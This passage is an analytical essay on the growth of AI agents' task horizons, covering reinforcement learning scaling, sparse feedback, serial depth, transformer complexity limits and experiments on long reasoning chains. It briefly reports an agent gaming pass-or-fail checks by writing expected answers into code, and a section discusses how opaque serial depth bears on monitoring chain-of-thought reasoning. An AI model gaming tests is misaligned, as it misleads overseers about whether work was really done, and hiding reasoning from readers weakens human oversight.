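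The factor of a million is much less certain than the argument about shares of spending, because it extrapolates from the single OpenAI chart that Epoch AI questions. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) provides better measurements, from experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. As computation increased, the success rate on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve, eventually levelling off. Some design choices only made the success rate rise faster, while others raised the level at which it flattened.

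The early part of a training run predicted the rest well, so reinforcement learning is more predictable than Ord's single chart could show. But the curves also mean that adding computation eventually stops helping if the model and the kind of problem stay the same. Continued growth then requires a stronger base model, a better method or new and harder tasks.

The strong growth in task horizons in 2026 does not refute Ord's argument, because pretraining also improved quickly that year. A clear test would need a period in which developers increased reinforcement learning while keeping the base model the same. The nearest example is OpenAI from 2023 to 2025, when horizons grew a hundredfold, but by Ord's account scaling reinforcement learning was still cheap then.

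### How little a long attempt teaches

In reinforcement learning on a long task, the model may work for hours and receive one score at the end. Zhimin Zhao points out in *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) that a pass or fail is a single bit of information, which doesn't show where a program went wrong or why. In supervised training, the model sees the correct answer at every token. At a log-perplexity of 0.91, each token carries 1.3 bits, though part of that is noise no model could predict. An attempt of 100,000 tokens that yields one bit therefore provides about 130,000 times less information per token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training.

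A pass or fail carries a full bit only if both outcomes are equally likely. With a success rate of p, an attempt provides at most

I = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. If an agent nearly always fails, another failure teaches it almost nothing. The table combines this formula with the half-life model, for an agent with a half-life of ten hours.

| Task length | Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per 100 human-hours attempted |
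|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 71% | 0.87 | 17 |
| 10 hours | 50% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 20 hours | 25% | 0.81 | 4.1 |
| 40 hours | 6% | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 80 hours | 0.4% | 0.04 | 0.05 |

If the cost of an attempt is proportional to task length, a bit of information from an 80-hour task costs nearly 400 times as much as one from a five-hour task. Developers therefore have good reason to train agents on tasks the agents can already do about half the time, and to move to longer tasks as the agents improve. Even then, each doubling of an agent's 50% horizon doubles the cost of a bit, because an attempt at a task of that length always yields one bit.

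This calculation does not give an upper limit, because some bits are more valuable than others. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created. Selecting one good habit from the many a model already has, such as testing its code before submitting it, may take few bits and help on tasks of every length. Teaching a skill the model lacks would take far more. The hundredfold growth in horizons up to 2025 shows that training on sparse scores can lengthen horizons a great deal, at least while the model has useful abilities left to draw out.

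Scoring intermediate steps provides more information per attempt than scoring only the final result. A 40-hour programming task might have 50 separate tests, or a second model might judge each stage. Zhao notes that such signals need engineering specific to each field. They also give the agent more to exploit. An agent can already easily game a single pass-or-fail score by writing the expected answers into the program, and METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol doing something similar when evaluating it.

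A large developer can afford to make long tasks. Paying people $100 an hour to solve each task once, to confirm that it is possible, would cost $40 million for 10,000 week-long tasks, or about a thousandth of what Anthropic was spending on computing in a year. The AI's attempts would cost more. If each attempt costs an illustrative $10 for every hour the task takes a person, 64 attempts at each task would cost $256 million. For 10,000 month-long tasks, the solutions would cost $167 million and the attempts about $1.1 billion.

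Ordinary use of agents also supplies long tasks. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Records of that work contain experts' corrections and show which results people kept. But the feedback varies in quality, and customers may not allow a developer to train on their work.

### Sourbut's argument that horizons track data

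Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, proposes that data explain the whole trend. He treats a long task as many subtasks drawn from a common pool. P is the fraction of that pool that an agent cannot yet do, and it corresponds to the error rate per step in the half-life model. Horizons therefore grow exponentially if P shrinks exponentially.

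Sourbut's best guess is that P shrinks because agents have seen more and more examples similar to each subtask. If P falls as a power of the amount of relevant data, D, then

h ∝ Dᵃ

and the growth rate of the horizon is *a* times the growth rate of data. He gives no value for *a*, but earlier figures allow a rough estimate. Horizons grew 3.4-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, and estimates of dataset growth range from 2.4-fold to 3.7-fold, which puts *a* between 0.9 and 1.4. For the recent period, Sourbut guesses that the supply of practice data from automatically checked tasks was growing about tenfold a year. Horizons that double every 3.6 months also grow tenfold, so *a* is about 1.

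He expects slower growth because producing practice data takes computation. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the computing budget, the supply of data can grow only as fast as computing does, about fourfold a year. After developers have bought most of the available chips, it could grow only as fast as hardware improves, about 1.5-fold a year. With *a* = 1, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to six months, and then to more than 20 months.

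Some of the evidence fits his picture well. When METR has an agent repeat the same task, the runs usually all succeed or all fail, as one would expect if the agent either knows how to do every part or lacks something it needs. Random slips would produce more mixed results. Patel and Han's finding that better data contributed more than better recipes also fits.

Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of model sizes is harder to reconcile with the theory. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on roughly the same 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba did much the same for Qwen 2.5. Within each family, models trained with more computation still had longer horizons, and because the amount of text was fixed, more computation meant a larger model. Whitfill and colleagues estimate an exponent of 0.45, so a model 50 times larger would have a horizon almost six times as long. Sourbut could answer that a larger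 model extracts more evidence from the same text, but then the horizon depends on model size as well as on data.

He acknowledges that inference raises a similar difficulty. Agents solve more tasks when they are allowed to think for longer, even though this adds no training data. He suggests that extra thinking helps mainly with subtasks at the edge of an agent's ability, where the agent can more effectively combine what it has learned.

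Anthropic's history partly tests whether data drives the growth in task length. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded in its study of the company that a trove of new data could have started the faster progress but could not explain why it lasted. METR favors the explanation that Anthropic used AI in its research. This does not rule data out, because researchers may have used AI to produce better training data.

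The theory is also hard to refute, because "data" covers web text, practice attempts and whatever an agent discovers while working. Sourbut recognises that the relevant kind would be hard to measure. In May 2026 he predicted that growth would become less steep "quite soon", but the figures reported in November do not yet show this. He was nervous about the prediction because many people have wrongly announced that AI progress was about to stall.

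### Judgment without clear feedback

Sourbut's theory also implies that practice in software and mathematics will transfer poorly to fields with few similar examples. METR's November 2026 evaluations, by Kinniment and colleagues, included more open-ended work than the earlier suites. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did less well than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Horizons kept growing exponentially on tasks that software can check.

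According to the article, this is because reinforcement learning works less well where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. Zhao's theory predicts the same. He ranks learning problems in five levels, from those where no observation can separate right from wrong answers to those where a program can verify every output immediately. In his theory, improvement with scale is predictable only at this top level.

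METR's result is stronger evidence for a limit on tasks without good feedback than for a limit on long tasks. Scoring a philosophical argument takes a person far less time than many of the programming tasks that agents now complete. Long tasks often do have poor feedback. The value of a research programme, for example, may become clear only after months or years. But a month-long programming job with a complete set of tests has much better feedback than a five-minute judgment about an essay.

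The missing feedback could matter in two ways. Models may have had too little training in judgment, which would be a data limit. Or they may rely on scores while they work, trying ideas until the score improves, and do badly without them. In the TasteVal experiments, withholding the scoring method roughly halved Opus 5's efficiency relative to experts who could see their scores. This result covers only four tasks, but it suggests that models rely on scores, a problem that more training data might not fix.

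Success rates at OpenAI do not closely follow the quality of feedback either. Agents were far less reliable at writing code for serving models than at monitoring training runs, although software can test code quickly. They launched training runs successfully only 35% of the time. Task difficulty, unfamiliar internal systems and how people assign the work presumably also matter.

If the data explanation is right, task length should grow at different speeds in different fields. Time horizons on METR's programming tasks could keep doubling every few months while agents remained poor at deciding which month-long project to start. A benchmark made up only of checkable tasks would not measure this difference.

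Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, think developers may overcome a shortage of good data relatively smoothly by training on what AI systems generate when they act in simulations and in the real world. They consider it equally possible that present methods will reach their limits by the end of the decade. Simulations suit software, where a test takes seconds, but real projects are slower. A developer that ran 1,000 six-month projects side by side would collect 2,000 results a year, but a model could not learn from any of them until the first six months had passed.

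## The argument from steps that must be done in order

According to the argument from serial depth, AI task length will eventually stop growing because many steps in a project need the results of earlier steps. Extra copies of a model can run more projects at once, but they cannot start a step until the results it needs exist. These chains of dependent steps limit how fast anyone can finish a task. They limit how long a task an AI system can complete only if the system also makes too many errors along the way or has to wait too long.

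### Work, serial depth and Amdahl's law

Suppose a web service has failed and repairing it takes six steps of one hour each. Step A is to read the error log, which suggests three possible causes. Steps B, C and D check the database, the network and the configuration. Step E is to write a repair based on all three checks, and step F is to test it. As a diagram, with arrows pointing to the steps that need an earlier result:

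A → (B, C, D) → E → F

The work is the total of all the steps, or six hours. The serial depth is the length of the longest chain, which runs from A through one of the checks to E and F and takes four hours. One person needs six hours for the repair. Three people need four hours, because they can do the checks at the same time, and a thousand people also need four. In general, if W is the work and D the depth, N workers need a time of at least

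T ≥ max(W/N, D)

Project planners call the longest chain of steps that must be done in order the critical path. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating coding agents, calculates the speed-up from unlimited agents by dividing the total work by the length of this path. In the example, the speed-up is 1.5.

Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967, is a simpler version of the same idea. It divides a task into a share s that must be done in order and a remainder that splits evenly among N workers. If one worker takes a time of 1, N workers take s + (1 − s)/N, so the speed-up is

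S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a fifth of a task is serial, four workers finish it 2.5 times faster than one, 16 workers four times faster and 100 workers 4.8 times faster. No number of workers can make it more than 1/s times faster, where s is the serial fraction, so the limit here is five times. A task of this kind that takes one worker 40 hours takes any number of workers at least eight.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI agents. The serial share is the part of a project that is new enough to need human thought, and extra agents speed up only the routine part. This share depends on both the project and what AI can do, so it would shrink if agents learned to make some of the decisions that people make now.

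The standard reply to Amdahl is Gustafson's law, from 1988. People with more workers often take on a larger task instead of finishing the same one sooner. As *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) explains, Amdahl keeps the serial share fixed while Gustafson lets it change with the size of the system. The speed-up becomes

S = s + (1 − s) · N

where s is now the serial share of the time that the N workers take. With s at a fifth, 100 workers do about 80 times as much as one worker could in the same time, and the serial steps make up only 0.25% of the enlarged task.

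The law that better fits long tasks depends on what makes them long. Translating a thousand documents instead of one adds work but no serial depth, while debugging a more complicated system usually adds both. METR does not count a bundle of separate problems as one long task, so its longest tasks should be more like debugging.

Some ordinary computer tasks offer little room for parallel work. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tested agents that operate programs through the screen. It compared the total length of a task's subtasks with the critical path, the longest chain of subtasks that must be done in order. The ratio, which is the maximum speed-up from parallel work, was about 1.1 for serial tasks and 2.2 to 2.3 for tasks that divide well. By Amdahl's law, a maximum speed-up of 2.2 means that about 45% of the task is serial.

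### Three claims about long chains

The argument from serial depth mixes three claims:

- A model can do only a limited number of steps in order during a single pass through its layers.
- A long chain of steps takes a long time, even for a fast model.
- A long chain gives errors more chances to accumulate.

A model can get past the limit on how many sequential steps it can do in a single pass by writing out intermediate steps. Faster chips and shorter experiments reduce the time those steps take. Errors matter less if models make fewer of them or notice and repair more.

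### What one pass through a model can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each process all the tokens at the same time. To produce one token, the model passes the text through the stack once. A longer text gives each layer more to process in parallel but adds no layers, so the model can do almost no additional steps one after another.

Complexity theory makes this precise by comparing models with circuits of simple logic gates, which compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers immediately.

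*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a tighter limit. It assumes that the model stores every number with a fixed number of bits and rounds after each addition, as real hardware does. Such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A person could do this by reading the string from left to right and keeping track of a single bit.

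### What chain of thought adds

A chain of thought removes the fixed limit because the model reads the tokens it has already written before it produces the next one. Li and colleagues prove that, with T intermediate steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Their construction uses one step per gate. The model looks up the gate's two inputs in the text so far, computes the result and writes it as the next token. Later gates can then use this result in the same way as the original input.

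Merrill and Sabharwal work out how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the number of steps it takes. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Steps before the answer | What a transformer can compute | Assumption behind the gain over no steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | – |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that need very little memory (class L) | No problem known to gain |
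| Proportional to n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can, and possibly more | TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹ |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which ordinary computers can solve in such a number of steps | TC⁰ is smaller than P |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because there are few possible chains of that length. A parallel circuit can try all of them at once and keep the consistent one.

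The results about what chain of thought makes possible are proven, although for somewhat idealised transformers. Most of the results about what is impossible without it depend on conjectures, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Almost all complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If the two classes were equal, shallow circuits could solve every problem in P, and there would be no theoretical reason for a model to need a long chain of thought.

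One result by Li and colleagues does not depend on such a conjecture. The task is to find the final order of five objects after a long list of rearrangements. This problem provably lies outside AC⁰, so a transformer with fixed-precision numbers cannot solve it for long lists in one pass, but it can with a chain of thought.

Their experiments show the same difference. Small transformers without a chain of thought found the right position only about 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. With a chain of thought, they did well. Li and colleagues also trained transformers to predict the intermediate results without letting them read those results back, and these models failed too. The improvement therefore came from the additional sequential steps, not just from the extra information during training.

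These theorems establish what a model with suitable parameters could compute, but not whether training would find those parameters. They also apply to inputs that grow without limit, so they do not give the length at which a particular model starts to fail. The limit on a single pass matters little for agents on long tasks, because they write thousands or millions of tokens and can use each one in later steps.

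### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to progress in AI. They argue that progress on many important problems requires more computation in sequence, and that adding parallel computation is not enough.

They call a problem parallel if it belongs to the class TC and inherently serial if it doesn't. TC allows deeper circuits than TC⁰, with depth growing as a fixed power of the logarithm of the input length. For an input of a million items, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20, so a circuit whose depth is the square of the logarithm has about 400 levels instead of a million. It is again a conjecture that some problems in P are inherently serial, since this requires TC to be smaller than P.

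Liu and colleagues' clearest example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine a cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The system can carry out any computation, so if the conjecture is true, there is no general shortcut for predicting a cell's state after many updates. They make the same claim for colliding particles, for decisions in which each choice affects later ones, and for mathematics questions.

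The case for mathematics questions is weaker. It rests on the resemblance between school word problems, which are networks of arithmetic operations, and a more general problem that theorists believe is inherently serial. A word problem with five operations needs very little depth, even if the general problem needs a lot. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their classification describes the hardest cases, that parallel methods may solve most practical cases, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

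They also cite experiments in which one long chain of thought did better on mathematics benchmarks than a majority vote among shorter chains with the same total number of tokens. But on Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that at least one of ten short attempts was correct more often than a single long attempt was, although a user would still have to recognise the correct answer.

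The hypothesis matters for attempts to make AI faster. Diffusion models start with noise and refine their whole output over many rounds, so they can produce many tokens at once. Liu and colleagues prove that such a model remains within TC⁰ even with infinitely many rounds, if the network doing the refining is in TC⁰, is well trained and produces an output of fixed size. Replacing a chain of thought with this kind of refinement could therefore save time but lose the ability to work through a long series of steps that must be done in order.

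This argument does not imply a ceiling on task length. Liu and colleagues recommend more serial computation, through designs that perform more steps in order and processors that run each step faster. Growth in task length would slow only if developers could not provide that computation. By Ord's estimate, the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold in seven years, so agents can now take far more steps.

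### Opaque serial depth

The number of sequential steps a model can compute before it writes the next token also matters for safety. Researchers read the chain of thought to check what a model is doing, which works best if the model cannot reason at length without writing anything down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between two points that people can read, such as one token and the next.

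For a network that computes a function f, the depth is

depth(f) = min over circuits C of (longest path in C)

The serial depth of a function f is the smallest number of levels in any circuit that computes f and whose size is at most a fixed power of the number of the network's parameters. This size limit excludes enormous lookup tables, which could replace almost any computation with a single search. Each gate combines two numbers or applies a simple function to one. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n levels, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on.

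Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper limit from the network's own structure. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 27 billion parameters, it is

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum text length, this comes to 11,662 levels, and doubling the length adds only 20. For the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, the upper limit is 4,490. A level is one elementary arithmetic operation, far less than a step of reasoning, and the model may use much less depth than the limit allows.

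Other designs could compute much more without writing anything down. In a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each token to the next, the opaque depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. It also grows with each step in a model that feeds its internal state back into itself instead of choosing a word. If limited depth per token ever held back long tasks, developers could change the design, but people might then be unable to read much of the model's reasoning.

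### How long a chain takes

Suppose a task consists of 10,000 steps that each depend on the one before, and an agent writes 500 tokens per step. At 100 tokens a second, it needs

10,000 × 500 / 100 = 50,000 seconds

or about 14 hours. A thousand copies of the agent would need just as long. Generating tokens ten times faster would cut the time to 1.4 hours.

Faster models do not shorten the time an agent spends waiting for other processes. A program's tests may take minutes to run, a training experiment may take hours, and a cell culture takes days to grow. The table adds these waits to the same chain.

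| Waits in the chain | Time at 100 tokens a second | Time at 1,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 100 test runs of five minutes | 22 hours | 10 hours |
| 100 experiments of six hours | 614 hours | 601 hours |

When the experiments are included, a model that runs ten times faster saves only 2% of the time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) makes a similar calculation for chip design. If producing candidate designs takes a fifth of the total time, making that stage 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.235, and producing them instantly would raise that only to 1.25.

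Waits also reduce the benefit of dividing work among agents. In *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026), parallel agents repaired programs of 32 modules in an estimated 4.1 minutes, compared with 15.3 minutes for a single agent. This made them 3.7 times as fast, but they were only 2.4 times as fast when each verification took a minute. For programs of eight modules with five-minute verifications, the parallel agents took longer than the single agent.

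People have to do dependent steps in order too. If a person needs 30 seconds for each of the 10,000 steps, the chain takes 83 hours of work, six times as long as the agent needs. This is consistent with METR's finding that agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. People also have to wait for the same experiments. A deep task may therefore take a long time without putting AI at a disadvantage, and a time horizon measures only human working time.

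### Errors in multistep explanations

Errors are a better reason to expect trouble on long chains, since even a small error rate per step compounds. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) gives an early measurement of how well a language model handled multi-step reasoning. Its dataset consists of 1,840 school science questions, each with a tree that shows how known facts combine into intermediate conclusions and finally into the answer. For example, the facts that a mirror is a reflective object and that a reflective object reflects light together imply that a mirror reflects light.

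The paper's introduction gives an average of 2.7 reasoning steps per tree, but its description of the dataset gives a total of 5,881 steps, which makes the average 3.2. Half of the trees have one or two steps, and the largest has 17.

Dalvi and colleagues trained a model with 11 billion parameters to build these trees from the necessary facts mixed with irrelevant ones. The share of trees that matched the annotators' version completely fell sharply with size:

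| Steps in the tree | Test questions | Perfect trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 79.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 17.9% |
| 3 | 52 | 0% |
| 4 | 38 | 7.9% |
| 5 | 28 | 0% |
| 6 or more | 51 | 0% |

If errors had been independent, the decline would have been much gentler. With a success rate of 79.3% per step, 63% of two-step trees and 50% of three-step trees would have been perfect.

The scoring method probably accounts for part of the difference. A large tree can often be arranged in several valid ways, but only the annotators' arrangement counted as perfect. In an easier version of the task, which had no irrelevant facts, people judged 58% of a sample of 50 trees correct, compared with about 36% under automatic scoring.

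The number of steps in a tree measures its total work, not its depth. If two separate conclusions feed into a third, the tree has three steps but a depth of two. In the results, one model from 2021 did worse on explanations with more steps. Dalvi and colleagues do not forecast how later models will perform or propose a limit on the length of reasoning.

### Whether long tasks are deep

An agent can take many steps on a task that does not need them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that performs 50 actions because it keeps failing at one simple subtask. The paper therefore measures a task by its intrinsic horizon, the smallest number of actions that the best possible strategy needs. This excludes wasted effort but does not distinguish the total number of actions from the number that must be done in order.

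Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, measure the two separately for tasks on a computer's command line. In each turn, an agent sends a batch of commands and then reads the output. They define work as the smallest number of command lines that would complete the task if the agent already knew everything about the computer. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in order because the agent has to read one output before it can choose the next commands:

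D = min over strategies of (max over starting states of the number of turns)

The starting states differ in details that the instructions leave open, such as software versions and file contents. A strategy must work for all of them, so an agent cannot reduce the depth by guessing correctly. Depth does not increase if the agent can write a script in advance that handles each possible output.

To estimate depth, Huang and colleagues told two models how many turns they had, from one to 80, and recorded the smallest limit at which either model succeeded. They tested 734 tasks from six datasets. Of the 296 automatically generated tasks that the main model could solve, 94% needed three turns or fewer. In the TMax dataset, the published average was 16.3 turns, but the median depth was one, so a single batch of commands was enough for the typical task. Of the 105 solved tasks that people had written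 or reviewed, only 11 had a depth of five or more.

These figures may understate how deep the datasets are, because a task that no model solved has no depth estimate. In two of the datasets, the main model solved fewer than a third of the tasks. The measure also excludes the chain of thought within a turn, so a task with a depth of one may still require long reasoning. It does show that the number of turns an agent takes is a poor guide to depth.

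Huang and colleagues then built 105 tasks in which later parts depend on problems that appear only when the agent runs the software. The solved tasks had a median depth of 40 and typically took the main model 13 minutes. Each of six recent models completed fewer than half of the 105 tasks. Across the older datasets written or reviewed by people, deeper tasks also had lower success rates after adjusting for the amount of work. Depth therefore seems to make tasks harder, but a task with a depth of 40 can still take a model only minutes, and a task's depth cannot be determined from human working time alone.

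### From depth to a ceiling

Depth could make task length level off only if longer tasks are deeper. This is plausible for METR's suite, but Huang and colleagues did not audit those tasks. If long tasks mostly add parallel work, as in Gustafson's version, depth may grow much more slowly than task length.

Even if depth grows in proportion to task length, task length has a ceiling only if there is a maximum number of sequential steps that AI systems can perform. The complexity results do not establish such a maximum, because a model can extend its chain of thought. Amdahl's law does not establish one either, because it limits the speedup from adding workers, and a single agent doing the steps in order does not need more workers to finish the task.

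Because errors compound, each model usually fails at tasks beyond a certain length. This length has increased for years as models have improved, so it would reach a ceiling only if the error rate per step stopped falling. That might happen, but serial depth is not a reason to expect it.

Elapsed time could slow the measured growth even if ability keeps improving. METR can run many attempts in parallel, but this doesn't shorten any single attempt. Suppose agents work six times as fast as people and must do every step in order, and the horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every four months. An attempt at a 40-hour task would take under seven hours. After about 35 months, the horizon would be roughly 17,500 hours, or almost nine years of human work, and a single attempt would take four months.

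From then on, testing would take longer than developing the next model. If new models kept arriving on schedule, tests would show the next three doublings after successive intervals of eight, 12 and 20 months. Reinforcement learning on such tasks would face the same delay. Growth would therefore slow, but without a fixed ceiling.

The date when a single attempt would take four months depends on how fast agents work. It would come about 13 months later if agents worked ten times faster, and four or five months later if dividing tasks among parallel agents sped up the work by a factor of 2.2. Waiting for experiments would make it come sooner. If waits slowed agents to the speed of a person, it would come after only about 25 months of growth, when the horizon would be roughly a year and a half of human work.

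## Experiments on long chains of dependent steps

In controlled tests, language models have completed from fewer than five to more than 2,000 dependent steps before their success rate fell below a set level. The number varies with the task and with whether the model can write out its reasoning. Several papers propose a limit, but each applies to one kind of problem, and the lowest limits come from older models without tools. Agents with tools also fail more often when more parts of a task depend on each other, although the amount of work also grew in those tests.

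### Following a plan that is already supplied

A model can fail a long task because it doesn't know what to do next or because it carries out a step incorrectly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures only the second kind of failure, by giving the model both the plan and the facts it needs. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of a set of five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

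They first tested four versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and three of Google's Gemma 3, ranging from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, without letting the models write out their reasoning. All except the smallest model in each family got the first addition right nearly every time. But even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant error rate, that would mean an error in at least 4.5% of turns. Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, even though the task needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary. The gains did not shrink with size, but three or four sizes per family are too few to show that this holds generally.

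Models made mistakes at a higher rate in later turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns before asking for the next answer. With every earlier answer corrected, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text accounted for some of the decline. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy further, and the drop grew with the share of wrong answers. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a record full of errors with more errors. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 lost almost no accuracy after 100 correct turns but still did worse when earlier answers were wrong.

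Self-conditioning cannot cause the first mistake, because the record is correct until then. If one mistake ruins the task, only the effect of length matters, and for very large models that effect was small over 100 turns. Self-conditioning does more damage on real tasks, where an agent could still repair its first mistake but becomes more likely to make another. Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. The share was 33% in simulated online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. These are rough estimates, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it lacks the skill to avoid it.

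Prompting models to write out their reasoning did not remove the effect, but versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show it. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same whether the earlier answers in their history were wrong or correct. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have led the models to handle each turn independently.

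### What written steps add

Sinha and colleagues then gave models a whole list of words in one turn and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models could handle more than six words. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, handled more than 100. The chain was therefore at least 25 times as long with written steps, although R1's additional training may account for part of the gain.

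The table shows results for the leading reasoning models of mid-2025. The last column gives the error rate implied by each length, assuming errors are independent and equally likely at every step.

| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |

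All four models would score almost perfectly on a test of single additions, but GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could.

The limit of six words is lower than theory requires. A transformer could in principle add a long list of numbers in a single pass, because addition can be done in parallel, but the tested models had not learned to do it. Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, a problem that theorists believe becomes inherently serial as the chain grows. The models failed to multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but handled much longer chains with it. The failure at two matrices is also a practical weakness rather than a theoretical limit, since one small product involves a fixed amount of arithmetic.

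### Permutation puzzles without and with a solver

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes the strongest claim of a ceiling. In its main test, a model must turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's depth, which ranged from one to 60, is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5, took the test and could write out their reasoning. Accuracy fell below 50% at depths of 19 to 31, depending on the model. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50.

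Guo and colleagues explain the decline with an error rate that rises along the chain:

ε(d) = ε₀ + c · d

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the start, d is the position in the chain and c is the increase per step. The chance of getting through m steps without an error is then at most

exp(−ε₀ · m − c · m(m + 1)/2)

For GPT-4o, they estimate ε₀ at 2% and c at 0.1 percentage points. With these values, the formula gives a 50% chance of success at about 22 steps, compared with 35 if the error rate had stayed at 2%. For a 95% chance, the limit is between two and three steps.

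They attribute the rise to the transformer's attention mechanism, which selects the earlier text that matters for the next token. They argue that attention spreads over more text as the chain grows, so the model loses track of the current state. The evidence for this is thin. In five open models, attention did become more spread out as chains grew, but by their calculation the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. They assume that a second effect, which they did not measure, accounts for the rest.

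Their case for an architectural limit also rests on training. They trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 correct solutions, and its accuracy on deep puzzles rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Training one small model on 5,000 examples cannot establish what the architecture allows. The 50% depth rises with model size, from 19 or 20 for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to 28 for those with 70 or 72 billion. By one curve that fits these four models, doubling the depth would take about 76 times as many parameters. Depth therefore grows slowly with size, but these results don't show a fixed limit.

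The results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that the number of steps a model can complete depends on the task. R1 had a 50% success rate at 29 swaps, which corresponds to an average error rate of 2.4% per swap. On Sinha and colleagues' lists, it handled more than 100 additions at 80% success, which corresponds to an error rate of at most 0.2% per addition. The additions require the model to track only a running total, while a puzzle with 16 items requires it to track every item's position and choose the swaps.

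The ceiling largely disappears with a suitable tool. On puzzles deeper than 20, the twelve models solved 17% to 42% by reasoning alone and 76% to 94% when they could call an exact solver. GPT-4o's accuracy with the solver fell only from 94% on the shallowest puzzles to 82% on the deepest. Most of the remaining failures came from errors in passing the puzzle to the solver or copying its answer. However, the solver does the entire search, so the test measures whether a model can hand over a well-defined problem, and many steps in a month-long project have no exact solver. Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 on finding software bugs, navigating websites and writing database queries. Accuracy on these tasks fell below 50% at depths of 19 to 26, and tools raised average scores from 21–36% to 84–93%.

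### How the ceiling depends on the kind of state

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of steps from 5 to 50 on three tasks. In the first, the model rotates and shifts the contents of a 3 × 3 grid. In the second, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. The third concerns alliances and rivalries among ten agents, where each new relationship can imply others, as when a new ally also becomes an ally of one's existing allies.

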